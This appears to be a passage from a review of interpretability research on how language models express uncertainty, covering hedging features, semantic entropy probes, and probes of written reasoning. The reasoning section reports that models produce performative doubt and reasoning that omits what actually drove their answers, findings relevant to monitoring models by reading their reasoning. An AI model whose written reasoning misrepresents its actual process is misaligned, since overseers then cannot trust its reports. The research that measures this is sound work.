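Most of the reduction in confident errors came from refusals, and only about a third came from wrong answers that gained a hedge. Random directions also helped a little. On one set of questions, they reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the hedging direction reduced them to 26.2%. So the hedging direction affects how a model expresses doubt, but the experiment is weaker evidence that this direction can fit a suitable hedge to each answer.

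In related work cited by Tran, Miao and Ungar found that the direction behind the confidence a model states as a number is nearly perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy.

### Features that turn "is" into "might"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the model is told that the pencil isn't in the white one. The model should then say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. If it is also told that the pencil isn't in the red box, it should say that the pencil "is" in the blue box.

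The researchers used a transcoder, a network that describes a layer's computation as a set of features of which only a few are active at a time. They found 20 features that were more active in the uncertain puzzles and pushed the model towards words like "might". They tripled the strength of these features on puzzles where the model had wrongly expressed certainty. The effect depended on how the model had to express its uncertainty:

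| Form of the answer | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| a word such as "might" or "could" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| a confidence score below 5 out of 5 | 241 | 1 |

The internal signal nearly always changed the model's wording but hardly affected the scores it gave. A researcher who asked this model only for a score would miss uncertainty that shows up in its wording.

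Suppressing the 20 features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty had no effect on the model's certain answers. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model sounds certain by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this. If so, a hedge from this model is better evidence about its internal state than a flat assertion, which may occur only because those features were too weak to override the default.

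The researchers tested only one model, which did not write out its reasoning, and the uncertainty came from the puzzles. Doubt about a half-remembered fact may work differently. The features did carry over to questions about what is likely in everyday life. When the researchers strengthened them, the model's answer changed from saying that someone "can" start a fire with kindling to saying that they "could".

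Data from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) also suggest that hedges are informative when they appear. It grouped two models' answers by how confident they sounded:

| Wording | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| none of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Answers were less accurate at each lower level of expressed confidence. Answers with no words indicating a level of confidence were less accurate than those marked as confident, and they made up 67% of Qwen's answers. A probe might be most useful for these answers, because a reader can't tell from the wording how confident the model is.

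### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, showed that a probe can estimate a model's uncertainty without labels for right and wrong answers. They built on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The researcher samples about ten answers and groups those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is

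H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ in meaning give 2.30. If six answers name one film director, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.90.

Sampling makes this method take 5 to 10 times as much computation as answering once. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict from a single activation whether the entropy would be high or low. The probes worked even at the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer. They also transferred to new question sets better than probes trained on correctness. However, they detected errors less well than the sampling methods that use the most computation.

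*Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer five times. Cho and colleagues measured this effect on questions about common misconceptions and found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. This weakness is serious for detecting errors but less so for interpreting hedges, because a model that always repeats a misconception has no uncertainty to express.

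Entropy can also help interpret a middling truth reading. If the bridge's date has a steady reading of 0.65 and the model gives several different dates when asked repeatedly, both measures suggest that the model is uncertain. If the model always answers 1931, the probe may be unable to read this claim.

Researchers still use entropy as a training target. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) probes for entropy in agents that search the web, where uncertainty can also come from limited search results or conflicting sources.

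### Doubt in written reasoning

When models reason before answering, their reasoning often includes expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this doubt is real in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Their probe predicts which of four options the model will finally choose, so it measures the model's commitment to an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token of the reasoning so far. They compared this probe with another language model that read the same text and judged whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

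On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. In one case, the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy and the reader's generally rose together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the two rose, with 0 meaning they rose in step. For DeepSeek-R1, the result was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

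Much of the later reasoning on easy questions was also unnecessary. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original performance.

However, the displayed doubt was not all performance. The researchers identified 215 of 522 MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. They counted how often DeepSeek-R1 changed course in these responses and in the rest:

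| Change of course, per 1,000 steps | Always confident | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realization | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |

Expressions of doubt were more than twice as common where the probe showed less confidence. In one response, the model leaned towards an answer that was correct for Python 2, then changed its answer after identifying that the question was about Python 3. The probe's reading changed at about the same point.

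*Reasoning Theater* states in its summary that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. That is too strong, because the always-confident responses in the table still contained 20 changes per 1,000 steps. Difficult questions may also lower a model's confidence and make it reconsider more often, without either effect causing the other.

Reconsiderations also don't consistently follow shifts in the probe's reading. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, they were twice as common just after a shift as at other times, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shifts. A researcher can therefore use the probe to judge whether a whole response contains real uncertainty, but not whether a particular "wait" reflects it.

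"Performative" may also be too harsh a word for some of this reasoning. A person who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly check it, and the check may look unnecessary only because it didn't change the answer.

Other studies have found that probes can reveal what written reasoning leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning didn't reflect the change. The size of the forecast change had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probed activations but only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes can detect when a chain of reasoning is based on corrupted input, whereas the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

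### Where the procedure can fail

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which most users of commercial models don't have. They may not always lose much by relying on the model's output instead. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared the two approaches at predicting when a model would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. A probe achieved an AUROC of 0.760, and a method based on the entropy of the model's output achieved 0.727, a difference too small to be conclusive with 135 groups of problems.

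Extraction is fairly reliable on ordinary factual text. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). They found that only one misrepresented its source, while another 13 were accurate but impossible to understand without the surrounding text. A probe would still return a number for a claim like "She was 50 when she passed away", with no sign of a problem. The check covered long factual answers, so it doesn't show how well extraction works on heavily hedged sentences, where the claim is harder to separate from the hedge.

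The readings are hardest to interpret on contested subjects such as Keynesian economics. Claims on these subjects have no settled labels, so nobody can check whether a reading of 0.7 means the same for them as it does for claims about cities. The probe may also be responding to how plausible a claim sounds. The role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues makes this somewhat less worrying, because the direction that separated falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. For a contested claim, a researcher can still report whether the readings are steady and whether they reverse when the claim is negated, without presenting their mean as a credence.

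Finally, a number may mislead readers more than the hedge it is meant to explain. Meyer and colleagues caution, though they didn't test this, that people may trust a precise figure too much even when the method behind it is well calibrated on average. In the invented example, readers could take "0.65" for a measurement when they would have taken "The bridge was probably finished in 1931" for a guess. Reporting that four wordings gave readings from 0.61 to 0.68 would be more informative, but that range would still leave out any error that affects all four readings equally.
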